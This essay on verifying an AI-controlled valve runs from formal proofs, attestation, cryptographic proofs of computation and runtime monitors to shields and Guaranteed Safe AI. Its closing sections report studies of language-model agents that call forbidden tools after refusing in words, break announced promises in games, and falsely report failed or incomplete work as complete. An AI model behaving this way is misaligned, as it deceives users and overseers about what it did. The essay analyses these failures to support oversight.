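
Chapar's server accepted duplicate packets and applied old updates again. The algorithm's proof assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code used a network protocol that can lose or repeat packets. If B's controller had the same bug and the network delivered an "open" command twice, the second copy could reopen the valve after a later command had closed it.

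Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs. IronFleet's specification also did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a program could satisfy it and still carry out a request twice.

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right and the part that the proofs covered. They had looked specifically for protocol bugs during a study of more than eight months, and they found that even mature unverified systems have many. The components that contained bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing tool aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three research prototypes. It also concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in the operating system or other parts of the trusted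 base.

### Programs and proofs written by AI

Writing proofs by hand has always been the main obstacle to verifying software, and AI is now reducing that work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) defines *vericoding* as having an AI system write code along with a proof that the code meets a formal specification. Many of the benchmark's tasks involve just one function. In some, the specification repeats an implementation of the algorithm, which makes the proof less informative because any mistake in the algorithm is also in the specification.

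A larger example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, written in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib and proved the code correct autonomously. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) names the project's author as Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, and the AI contributor as Claude Code, which worked on it in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. Two months is very quick for a verified library of this kind, however much Morrison contributed to those sessions.

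The main theorem is that compressing any data up to a stated maximum size and then decompressing it gives back the original. Testing could not establish this for every input. But the theorem would also be true of a "compressor" that copies its input unchanged, so showing that the files get smaller, or that other zip programs can read them, requires further theorems or tests.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports testing the library with 105 million automatically generated runs. The tests found no memory errors in the library's own code. They did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a way to make the program fail through its handling of archive files, which nobody had verified. Both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, like most of those in the study by Fonseca and colleagues. The runtime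 bug is more worrying because it can affect other Lean programs, even those carefully proved correct.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of automatic solvers, so that users need not trust the solvers. Users must still trust Isabelle's kernel and code generator, two ordinary compilers and the parsers that read the input, and no human had read those parsers. Independent reviews, which had to support their objections with concrete counterexamples, found errors in specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. The researchers also recommend verifying the step that prints the result, because a checker can reach the right verdict and print the wrong one. They advise testing that any two trusted parsers that read the same text interpret it the same way. Otherwise, one part of the system could prove something about a different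 problem from the one another part is solving.

In any case, A should be the one to write the specification. If B's agents write the parser and the connecting code, A should also have someone who doesn't depend on B review them.

### Is B running the code it shows?

Suppose B's controller is proved correct down to machine code, and B publishes everything. A reads the source and checks the proof, but the machine at B's site could still be running something else. The cooperating programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma face the same problem.

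*Attestation* is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which program a machine has loaded. A typical version has three steps:

1. **Measure.** When the machine starts, a component that software can't alter calculates a *hash* of the first program before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from all the program's bytes, and with a good method nobody can find two programs that share one. The first program then hashes the next program before starting it, and so on. A protected register keeps the record. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only replace the register's content r with the hash of r combined with a new measurement m. A program that starts later therefore can't erase the evidence of what ran before it.
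2. **Sign.** A sends a random number that it has never used before. The hardware signs the number together with the register's content, using a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents B from sending an old answer.
3. **Compare.** A checks the signature and the random number, then compares the record with the one it would expect from the verified program.

To make that comparison, A has to know exactly which bytes to expect. If A compiles B's source code with a slightly different compiler, the bytes and the hash will probably differ, even if the programs are equivalent. A can avoid this with a build process that always produces identical bytes. Compiling with CakeML inside HOL4 links the proof to the bytes more strongly, because it yields a theorem about one particular list of bytes. If the hash of that list matches the one in the record, A knows that the correctness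 proof is about the recorded program.

If everything matches, A knows that a machine with a genuine key had loaded the verified program when it made the record. Researchers have published weaknesses in several manufacturers' attestation hardware, so A has to trust the particular chip and its updates as well as the manufacturer.

The record also covers only what the machine measured. If the controller reads the tank's limit from a settings file that the machine didn't measure, B can change the limit without changing the hash. If the controller uses a neural network, A needs measurements of both the network's numerical weights and the program that runs it. A flaw in a measured program might let somebody alter it in memory after it has started, without changing the record. A also needs some way to know that the machine that answered is the one connected to the valve.

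Even a perfect answer shows only what the machine was running when it answered, and B could restart it with another program a minute later. A can ask again, but the valve may move between questions. It is better to make the valve respond only to commands signed with a particular key, and to have the hardware release that key only to a machine whose record matches. A different program then can't command the valve, provided that the verified controller never reveals the key. This helps enforce a promise not to do something, but it can't make B keep a promise to fill the tank, because B can always turn the machine off.

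### Proving what a model computed

With attestation, A has to trust a chip in B's possession. B can instead send its output with a cryptographic proof that it got that output by running a certain program on a given input. A can check the proof with much less work than running the program again. Unlike a proof in a formal system, a cryptographic proof leaves a tiny chance that a false claim will pass, and most methods also assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for B to solve.

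Checking a result can take less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a method in the 1970s that does this for matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in running a language model. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose B claims that the product of two square matrices M and N is P. A chooses a random list of numbers r and checks whether M(Nr) equals Pr. For example, suppose M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and N has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but B reports 51 instead of 50.

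- If A picks r = (1, 1), then Nr is (11, 15) and M(Nr) is (41, 93). B's matrix gives (41, 94), so A detects the error.
- If A picks r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and A misses it.

A check that uses random zeros and ones misses a wrong product at most half the time, so the chance that 20 independent checks all miss it is below one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns the standard way takes about a trillion multiplications, while one check takes about 300 million.

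A proof about a whole model has to do more, partly because B may want to keep the weights secret. B first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and expresses each step as an equation. The proof combines these equations using random numbers that B couldn't predict when it fixed the values in them, so an error in any step almost certainly shows up in the combination. A checks the result against the commitment, the input and the output.

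Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Later systems may well be faster, but many of today's leading models are much larger, and writing a long answer takes many successive calculations. Such proofs also usually use whole-number arithmetic, so B proves a run of a rounded version of the model, which may differ slightly from the version B normally uses.

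A valid proof shows that the committed model, given this input, produces this output. It doesn't show that the model gives good advice or that the input was the tank's true level. B could also prove that its model recommended opening the valve for six minutes and then open it for nine.

A could connect the proof to the action by putting a gate in front of the valve. The gate would accept a command only with a proof that the agreed model produced it from the current gauge reading. If the model needs 15 minutes for each proof, the gate can't respond in time to a tank that fills in eight minutes. Proofs for a small controller would take much less time, but then the gate could run the controller itself. The cryptographic proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the model is secret or too large for A to run.

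B can produce fewer proofs by committing to the input and output of every run and proving only the runs that A later selects at random. If A selects 1% of the runs, one false claim has a 99% chance of going undetected, but 300 false claims have only about a 5% chance of all going undetected. This can discourage a B that cares about being caught. But if one wrong command is enough to flood the building, A probably won't discover it until the flood has happened.

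## From a correct program to the right effect in the world

Suppose A has a theorem about B's controller that extends down to the processor's circuits, and good evidence that this controller is running. Whether the tank overflows still depends on the pipe, the valve and the gauge, which are not part of the program.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a machine runs it. An algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it by deduction. But a program on a machine is what Fetzer called a causal model of that structure, and its behaviour depends on electrical and mechanical causes. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs will do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

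That an instruction adds two numbers is true by definition in an abstract machine, but in a physical machine it is a prediction, which is false if the chip overheats. Doubt about a deduction's premises carries over to its conclusion, so if A is unsure that the inflow is 5, A should be just as unsure of a conclusion that depends on it.

Longer proofs don't change this. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to relate Signal's compiled code to a formal description of the processor. The processor in somebody's phone could still depart from that description. Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis, makes a similar point about hardware faults and users' mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal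 verification and that its own tests then found further defects. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but the study of verified distributed systems by Fonseca and colleagues also found defects that remained after verification.

Ten computer scientists answered Fetzer in *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal. They denied that program verification had ever aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later protested in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. If we take both sides at their word, they disagree much less than their tone suggests. In bridge design, which is also applied mathematics, engineers calculate with a model and then measure whether the steel and the ground fit it.

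B's theorem works the same way when read as a conditional. Given the proof, A can measure whether the premises hold instead of testing every possible sequence of commands. But yesterday's flow measurement is only inductive evidence about today's flow, so Fetzer's argument still has force against engineers who test a model once and then trust it. It has less force if the machine keeps testing the model as long as it runs.

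### Deriving an alarm from a proof

In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), André Platzer grants that a safety proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the physical model is adequate. *ModelPlex*, a method he developed with Stefan Mitsch, turns a proof about a physical model into a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks each new measurement or proposed action during operation to determine whether the model is adequate at that moment.

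The model of A's tank might describe one round of control, α, as follows. B reads the level x and chooses "open" or "shut", but may choose "open" only if x is at most 95. Water then flows for up to a minute, at 5 units a minute if the valve is open and not at all if it is shut. Platzer writes [α\*]S for "S is true after every possible run of any number of rounds", and ⟨α⟩S for "S is true after at least one possible run of a single round". Someone has already proved that if the level starts at or below 100, then [α\*](x ≤ 100).

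The monitor then comes out of a short calculation:

1. Call the previous reading x and the new one x⁺. The monitor must establish whether a single round could have led from x to x⁺, which is the formula ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺).
2. Replace the round by its effects. Either B chose "shut" and x⁺ = x, or B chose "open", x was at most 95, and x⁺ = x + 5t for some time t between 0 and 1.
3. Remove t, which the gauge doesn't measure. After "shut", the new reading must equal the old one. After "open", x must have been at most 95, and x⁺ must lie between x and x + 5.

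The result is arithmetic on two readings and a command, so a small program can evaluate it. Each step is also a proof. If the readings pass the check in every round, they form a possible run of the model, and the safety theorem applies to them. An engineer could have written a similar alarm by hand, but she would have had no theorem linking the alarm's silence to the tank's safety.

If the inflow is really 7, the first reading after a minute is 67. The monitor allows at most 65, so it raises the alarm with 33 units of space left. It also detects a valve that sticks open, because the level rises after a "shut" command. An inflow of 4 gives a reading of 64, which correctly passes because less water can't make the tank overflow. Mitsch and Platzer explain in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) that the monitors focus on the parts of the dynamics that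 matter to the proof and don't need to enforce the exact trajectory.

The monitor can check a command before it takes effect. If B proposes "open" at a level of 97, the condition x ≤ 95 fails and no water moves. The monitor can check the inflow only after the water has arrived. Engineers had used monitors to check commands since the 1990s, in designs called Simplex, where a simple trusted controller takes over from a complicated one. According to Platzer's overview, ModelPlex differs because it derives its monitors from the verified model, with a proof, and checks the model as well as the controller.

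This monitor cannot detect a stuck gauge. If the gauge sticks at 60, each pair of readings passes, because the model allows a round to take no time. The gauge at Buncefield showed a steady level for more than two hours before the tank overflowed, and a monitor of this kind would have accepted every reading. The designer can add a clock to the model, so that a full minute with the valve open must raise the level by 5. A stuck gauge then sets off the alarm after one minute, but so does a harmless drop in pressure. Letting the model's inflow vary between 4 and 5 would avoid most of those false alarms and still detect a stuck gauge.

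### How much room the fallback needs

An alarm helps only if there is still time to act on it. Suppose A's gauge can be wrong by 2 units in either direction, B takes a reading once a minute, and the valve needs a minute to close, during which water enters at the full rate. The inflow is 7, and the level starts at 60.

The monitor now has to allow for the gauge's errors. With an inflow of 5, the readings could rise by as much as 5t + 4 in t minutes, because the first might be 2 too low and the latest 2 too high. With an inflow of 7, they could rise by as little as 7t − 4.

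| Minute | True level at inflow 7 | Smallest rise the gauge might show | Largest rise that fits inflow 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 74 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 81 | 17 | 19 |
| 4 | 88 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 95 | 31 | 29 |

With luck, the fault shows up in the readings after one minute. In the worst case, the readings fit the model until minute 5, when the tank holds 95. The alarm is then correct, but the valve doesn't finish closing until minute 6, when the level has reached 102 and the tank has overflowed.

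Comparing only neighbouring readings would be worse still. If the gauge always reads 2 too low, the readings rise by exactly 7 each minute, and the monitor never raises the alarm because it must accept any rise up to 9. The monitor has to compare each reading with much older ones, so that the extra 2 units a minute add up.

A second rule can cover the worst case. B needs enough room for the gauge's error and for the water that arrives before the next reading and while the valve closes. If the inflow never exceeds 7, that comes to 2 + 7 × (1 + 1) = 16 units, so the fallback should close the valve as soon as the gauge reads above 84. With an inflow of 7, the reading passes 84 by minute 4 at the latest, when the true level is 88, and the level ends at 95. With an inflow of 5, the rule doesn't interfere with B's plan, because the gauge reads at most 82 at minute 4 and B has to start closing the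 valve at minute 5 anyway to finish at minute 6.

The proof of this rule also depends on the inflow never exceeding 7 units a minute. At 12, the tank could still overflow. But A can justify an upper limit more easily than an exact value, for example by fitting a pipe that can't carry more. The rule also depends on "shut" being safe, which it isn't for a tank that must not run dry.

Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to inaccurate sensors and to equipment that carries out commands imprecisely. They prove safety for the monitors combined with fallback controllers and apply the method to existing models of train control and road traffic.

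### From the monitor to the machine

Someone still has to program the monitor, and the program could contain the mistakes that the proof was meant to exclude. *VeriPhy*, which Brandon Bohrer, Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues published in 2018, generates the machine code automatically from the verified model, with a proof that the safety result survives each translation. The code wraps an untrusted controller, which could be a neural network, in a repeated cycle:

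1. Read the sensors.
2. Ask the untrusted controller for a command.
3. Check the command. If it fails, substitute a fallback command that the model's proof covers.
4. Carry out the command, wait, and read the sensors again.
5. Check the new readings against the physical model. If they fail, the theorem no longer applies, and the fallback is only the best action available.

The physical model uses real numbers, but a processor stores a limited number of digits, so VeriPhy calculates with intervals that must contain the true value. If the level is somewhere between 94.9 and 95.1 and the limit is 95, the comparison has no certain answer, so the code treats the check as failed. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary closure, but it can't let an unsafe command through. CakeML's verified compiler then produces the machine code.

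Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on an inexpensive wheeled robot, which showed that the whole route from model to machine is practical, though only for a simple task. Researchers have used KeYmaera, the family of provers behind the method, to prove properties of much larger models. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists the European Train Control System, roundabout manoeuvres for aircraft, and an industrial system for avoiding mid-air collisions. These proofs are about models, and most didn't come with verified machine code.

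VeriPhy is about the best answer Fetzer's opponents could hope for. Its guarantee no longer assumes that the physics matches the model, because the code checks this as it runs. It still assumes that sensor readings are accurate within known limits and that the equipment carries out commands as specified, and it doesn't cover what happens after a physical check fails.

### Shields for agents that learn

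In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent that learned to run A's tank this way would have to flood it a few times before learning to avoid floods. A *shield* prevents this by blocking unsafe actions both during and after training.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. They treat control as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The algorithm starts with every state that doesn't violate the specification. It then removes states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding a forbidden or removed state, until no such states remain. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent within the remaining states. It can either give the agent a list of permitted actions in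 advance, or let the agent choose and replace any action that isn't permitted.

Looking several steps ahead matters. One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for a short time, to limit wear. Suppose A's valve must stay open for at least three minutes once it opens. At a level of 90, a check that looks only one minute ahead would permit opening the valve, because the level would then be 95. But by the time the valve could close, the level would be 105. The game calculation rules this out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 85.

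Safety during training can also speed up learning. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They calculated the probability that each move would lead to capture within a limited number of steps, and the shield blocked moves that were much riskier than the safest one available. With the shield, the agent needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes, both in Pac-Man and in a simulation of service robots. This kind of shield lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because every available move may be dangerous.

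A shield checks the agent's actions against a model but doesn't check the model itself. If the inflow is 7, a shield built for an inflow of 5 will still let B open the valve when the level is 85, and three minutes later the level will be 106. Nathan Fulton and Platzer (2018) combined reinforcement learning with ModelPlex to handle cases where the model is wrong. While the readings fit the model, the agent must choose among verified actions. When they don't, it may try other actions, because the verified ones have lost their guarantee. That makes sense for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, but for A's tank it would be better to shut the valve.

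### World model, specification, verifier

The methods so far protect machines whose surroundings fit into a few equations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes to build similar guarantees for much more capable AI systems. Their framework has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
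- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The guarantee is usually quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. Suppose the level of A's tank starts at 60 and changes at random each minute, rising by 10 with probability 1/3 and falling by 10 with probability 2/3, until the tank is empty or overflows at 110. To bound the probability of an overflow, the verifier can supply the formula V(x) = 2^((x − 110)/10), which equals 1 at 110 and 1/32 at 60.

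Each rise doubles V and each fall halves it, so the expected value after the next minute is ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × ½V, which equals V. Since V's average stays at 1/32 and V is never negative, it reaches 1 with probability at most 1/32, so the probability of an overflow is at most about 3%. Researchers call such a formula a *supermartingale certificate*. Finding one may take much ingenuity or a trained neural network, but checking this one took one line of arithmetic. As with a proof checker, an untrusted system can search for the certificate, and only the check has to be trusted.

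Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had made the stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to keep AI systems under control once they become more intelligent than people. Tests and trained habits may fail against an opponent that looks for their weaknesses, but even a highly intelligent opponent cannot make a false theorem true. They expect AI to do the hard work of finding proofs, so that people need only trust simple proof checkers. AI could also extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They also want hardware that runs a program only with a proof that the program complies with the rules, and that erases its secrets if someone tampers with it.

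The argument from intelligence is sound for the mathematical part, but an opponent who can't break a theorem can still look for a false premise. Tamper-proof hardware, for instance, relies on claims about sensors and materials that don't follow from the machine's definition.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson (2024) develops this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Like Fetzer, he insists that proofs give strong guarantees only about systems of symbols. He argues that the gap between symbols and the world is widest for the dangers that people most want to exclude.

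An AI system might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of how the resulting organism behaves in a human body, and biology has no model that precise. A proof about a physical device also requires information about the device's present state. Engineers would have to inspect the device in great detail, and do so again as it wore out. Dickson doubts that better AI will soon remove these obstacles, because they come from missing models and measurements, which a faster prover would not supply.

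The random tank shows how much can depend on the model. The proof contains no mistake, but if rises and falls are in fact equally likely, the probability of an overflow is 6 in 11, or about 55%, rather than the 3% in the certificate. More generally, suppose a certificate bounds the probability of harm at one in a million, but A thinks there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. A can then be confident only that the total risk is below about 1%, and a better certificate would hardly lower that figure.

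Defenders of the approach have three main replies. The first is that a safety model needs to set limits on what may happen but can be vague about the rest. The fallback for A's tank needed only an upper limit on the inflow, not a forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow world models that leave many possibilities open, and a verifier can require the guarantee to hold for all of them. For the random tank, the guarantee could cover every probability of a rise up to 1/3.

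Engineers can also choose which property to prove. Nobody can prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, but one might prove that a DNA synthesiser's control software prints only sequences with a valid signature from a licensing body. Third, a monitor can replace many detailed inspections by measuring the quantities that the proof depends on.

These replies work well for equipment that people design to be predictable, and less well for the pathogen. The signature only transfers the difficult judgement to whoever issues the licence, and no sensor can detect that a theory of the immune system is incomplete. Limits wide enough to be certainly true may be too wide to permit anything useful. If A knew only that the inflow was below 40 units a minute, the margin for the fallback would be 82 units, and B could never start filling a tank that already held 60. So Dickson's objections count against Tegmark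 and Omohundro's claim to have found a general route to safety, but they don't rule out guarantees about narrower systems.

### What the British programme has demonstrated

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, succeeded him.

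The original plan followed the paper closely. ARIA would fund tools for writing world models and specifications, then a "gatekeeper" AI that would use them to guarantee the safety of other systems. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, possible applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on methods for such applications.

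ARIA has since cancelled or redirected much of this. In November 2025 it dropped the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to gain the necessary skills soon. The agency later cancelled the second round of physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to offer a safer way to release dangerous capabilities than a general-purpose chat service, but companies had made such capabilities openly available sooner than expected.

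In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason for redirecting the £18 million to the tools. The programme was meant in part to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, and she judges that timely international agreement has become less likely. The tools are to be open-source, so that large numbers of AI agents can write models and proofs for people to inspect.

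The applications are now mainly in cybersecurity. ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million in total to find out whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Further teams can apply for between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for internet connections as a demonstration, including connections that control power grids and water systems. For A's tank, this could stop an intruder from sending a forged "open" command, but it wouldn't detect a rise in the inflow.

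ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, and at least seven had closed by September 2026. Among the physical applications, ARIA highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. These are reasonable early steps, but ARIA has not announced a measured safety result from a working system, such as a certified limit on the probability of failure compared with the failures that occurred.

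The best practical evidence that Ammann cites comes from HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. Verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter. This supports the choice of cybersecurity, where the environment to be modelled is mostly other software. It is weaker evidence about physical surroundings, because the testers were trying to break into the computers, not looking for weather conditions that the flight model had left out.

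Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems. Her plan describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering all three. This is essentially VeriPhy's arrangement on a larger scale. She leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (January 2026) reported Dalrymple's view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the most realistic course is technical work to control and limit the harm that AI systems can do.

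## Agents built on language models

Suppose the B that runs A's tank is a language model. The network at its centre takes a text, calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An ordinary program around the network, often called a *harness*, scans the output for *tool calls*, which are requests in an agreed format, such as `open_valve(minutes=6)`. The harness carries out each call and adds the result to the text.

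B can now write a flawless proof that opening the valve for six minutes is safe, promise to stop after six minutes, and then call for nine. The harness will carry out that call. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's thought experiment, A knew from B's design that B acts only on a proof. Here one network produces the proof, the promise and the call, and nothing checks that they agree. The proof does influence the call, because the network calculates each new piece of text from everything before it, and the two usually match. But A can't derive this from the design, so A has to measure how often they match.

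An agent may also fail to keep a promise to act later, because once the network finishes its answer, it does nothing until the harness runs it again. If B opens the valve, promises to close it in six minutes and ends its turn, the valve stays open unless something restarts B in time. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent has no means of keeping, which philosophers of language consider defective.

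*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes agents with some means of keeping such promises. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break agents that had email accounts, files and a command line. The harness ran each agent every 30 minutes by default and could also start tasks at set times, but before an upgrade on 10 February, scheduled tasks often failed to run. If B had to wait for a half-hourly run to close A's valve, the tank could overflow for more than 20 minutes first.

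### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counts these cases. When the prompts encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. When the prompts stressed safety, every model did better, and the rate fell to 1% for a Claude model.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same behaviour in open-weight models. They issued the call before declining the request in words, so the harness could already have acted by the time a user read the refusal. The combined rate for seven models was 33.6%.

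Testing a model in conversation is a poor way to predict what it will do with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) put 2,304 prompts to five models, both as ordinary chat and with tools available. In some cases, models used tools to act on as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside each network that accompanies refusals in chat. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when the model was choosing a tool call. Restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, so the weaker pattern doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

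Training a model to refuse in words sometimes improves its tool calls too. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* found three combinations of model and training method where this happened. But the same method made another model repeat fragments of tool calls, and two others stopped using their tools even for harmless requests.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Other researchers compare the values a model states with the options it picks. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 values, such as honesty or social power, in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic. They also had the models choose, separately, between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 0.564 out of 1 for alignment between its stated values and its choices.

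The score makes the result sound worse than it is, because F1 gives no credit for one of the two kinds of match, apparently the cases where the model both endorsed a value and acted on it. GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit to test whether ten language models act on the values they report. Each model filled in a standard questionnaire about its values, then chose among courses of action that each expressed a different value. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It was 0.41 for 47 people who did the same tasks, so people show this gap too.

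Both studies are indirect evidence for A's purposes, because the model's choice of an option from a list is still a statement about what to do, and no action follows from it.

### Promises in games

In games with payoffs, a model can gain by breaking its word. In one such game, each of four players has 5 tokens and may put any number of them into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the players. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends with 7.5 tokens. A player who promises 5 tokens but contributes none ends with 10.6 if the others contribute all of theirs as promised.

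*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six such games, each played once. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases. When a departure could benefit the model at the group's expense, the model made such a departure 38.4% of the time. But the researchers had assigned each announcement, told the model that it had made it, and instructed it to maximise its payout. A model that broke the promise was following its only instruction, so the 56.6% is weak evidence of how often models break promises they make themselves.

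In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and other colleagues let models write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then acted. When all five agents used the same model, the rates of broken promises depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
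|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

How reliably one of these models keeps its promises varies by setting, so a test in one setting is weak evidence about another. In the games where models broke the most promises, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. This suggests that A could learn something by reading B's plans, although the researchers caution that a plan is also generated text and may not reflect the calculation behind the action.

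Whether an agent keeps its promises doesn't determine whether the others do well. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, everyone does best if all order the cheap dish, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive one. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they broke almost every promise and earned nearly the best shared result. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing their orders truthfully, but they had never stopped ordering the expensive dish. So A needs B to operate the valve properly as well as be honest about it.

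Mixing models caused further trouble. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to adjust its order to the Claude agents' announcements, but the Claude agents gave those announcements little weight when they ordered.

A model that intends to keep a promise must also recognize when the promise no longer applies. If B promises A that it will close a valve, only A should be able to release B from that promise, not a colleague who tells B not to bother. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that, in simulated workplace chats, larger models let anyone release them from a promise by saying so directly, while smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them.

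### Reports of finished work

A will often see only B's report that the job is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such reports with the state of a database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent still told the customer that it had succeeded, for example by saying that a refund had gone through.

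It was only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. Advani suggests that independent verification may discourage false reports, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

These percentages cover only failed conversations, but A needs to know how often a report of success is false. There were 8,146 successes and 616 false reports of success. If every success was also reported as a success, about 7% of all reports of success were false. In telecom the figure was below 1%.

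The rate can be much higher when the work is long and tedious. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. All the files fitted into the models' working memory. The researchers counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared in the output of a tool. By this generous standard, the agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs:

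| What the report claimed in the 774 incomplete runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Misleading reviews (the first two rows) made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had covered every file missed 32%.

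The rates come from only five demanding tasks. The researchers designed them mostly by trying them out on Claude Opus, and made them large because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A language model judged what each report claimed, but the count of files came directly from the record of tool calls.

Delegation made little difference to honesty. Agents required to use subagents covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. An agent that relies on its subagents' reports can pass on their false claims.

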